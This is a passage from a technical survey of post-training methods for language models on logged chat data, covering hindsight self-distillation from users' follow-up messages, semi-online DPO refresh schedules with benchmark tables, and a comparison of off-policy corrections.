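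In their example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The method gives the model the original question again, this time with the objection included as a future message that should guide its answer. It doesn't generate a new reply. It measures how likely each token of the old reply is with the objection in view and without it:

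$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, x', y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})}$$

Here $s$ is the history, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply and $x'$ is the user's next message. If the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.03, the comma's score is $\log 0.05$, or about −3. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its score is +0.13. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so the model learns to stop after "YES".

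The method needs no second response, judge, reward model or filter for irrelevant messages. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout, because the question gave the model no reason to change the email. However, the signal depends on how well the model interprets the message, and the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from pressure to misbehave.

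In the on-policy version, the current model writes the reply and a user responds to it. The loss is then the distance between the model's predictions without and with the next message, averaged over replies that the model would write. For logged conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the formula but average over the replies in the log:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,\,y,\,x') \sim D}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x', y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

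The bar marks a target that training holds fixed at each update. The paper acknowledges that this version is biased. ChatGPT wrote the replies in WildChat, so training may correct a mistake the current model doesn't make. A model that would have answered "YES" gains nothing from the objection. The target comes from the current model, so training never pushes the model towards ChatGPT's wording as such, but the history and the reply are still off-policy.

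The experiments used WildFeedback. About 14,000 of its conversations include a follow-up message, and these yielded about 50,000 replies with a reaction. In the table, "hard prompts" are the maths and coding requests in Arena-Hard v2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: before | After | Hard prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 46.1 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 51.9 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
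| Olmo 3 7B, SFT version | 34.3 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO version | 50.4 | 51.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Only Qwen3-4B's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is large, and the learning rate was tuned on that model. Win rates on this benchmark usually have a standard error of one to two points, so the other three gains could each be due to chance, though all four models improved. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat conversations, without WildFeedback's selection for feedback, brought its win rate to 50.7% but lowered its hard-prompt score to 13.4%.

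The method improved Qwen3-4B, but ordinary SFT on the logged replies from the same conversations cut the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9% and lowered its scores for following instructions and for general knowledge. Many of those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, and users had often complained about them. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not train on preference pairs from these conversations, so their results don't show whether a user's next message is more useful for scoring tokens than for rewriting the response.

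### Replacing the data in rounds

The remaining option is to phase out the log. In iterated DPO, a developer trains on one set of preference pairs, uses the improved model to generate responses for the next set, and repeats. Semi-online DPO does this more often, copying the latest weights to the response-generating model every $s$ updates. Even when it uses as many responses as fully online training, the developer spends less time waiting because all the responses for the next $s$ updates can be generated in parallel.

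Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing every ten updates came close to refreshing at every update on AlpacaEval. Their other tests give a less uniform picture:

| Refresh | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Never | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
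| Every 10 updates | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 updates | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | Not tested |
| Every update | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

Refreshing every ten updates was about as good as refreshing after every update on three of the four measures, but clearly worse on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough in mathematics but made training on everyday requests unstable, at least with the settings used for those requests.

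Those everyday requests came from only 1,000 prompts, so a run of 1,500 updates, at 32 updates per pass, went through them about 47 times. The offline run reused its first responses on every pass, while the other runs had new ones each time. Part of the other runs' advantage may come from training on more distinct responses, regardless of how recently they were generated, although Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best version of each model rather than the last.

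During online training on mathematics, responses tended to become very short if the reference model stayed frozen while the policy was updated, so the developer may need to update the reference model too. Online training on everyday requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. With training on both everyday requests and mathematics, the score was 57.3%.

All the everyday requests were opening messages, so the experiment shows how often to refresh responses but not histories. Generating new histories takes far more resources than generating new responses, and regenerating whole conversations once has so far added only 0.3 points in REFUEL's second round and 0.7 in DRIFT. It may make sense to refresh responses every few updates and histories much less often, but none of these experiments tested that schedule.

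The table compares the corrections by the mismatch they address.

| Correction | Responses by another writer | Histories by another writer | Stale data | What it needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights over all turns | Yes, if the log covers them | Yes, if the log covers them | Yes | The writer's token probabilities and a huge log |
| Averaged weights for each turn | Slightly | No | Slightly | The writer's token probabilities |
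| WPO | Partly | No | Partly | Nothing |
| DPO weighted against the reference model | No | No | Partly | Nothing |
| DRIFT | Yes, by replacing the log | Yes, by replacing the log | Only if repeated | An automatic checker |
| Hindsight self-distillation | Partly | No | Partly | Nothing, if users replied |
| Mixing sources | Partly | No | No | A second source of responses |
| New responses at logged turns | Yes | No | Only if repeated | A judge |
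| Expert takeover | No | Yes, up to the takeover | Only if repeated | An expert and a live task |
| New conversations in rounds | Yes | Yes | Mostly | A real or simulated user and a judge |
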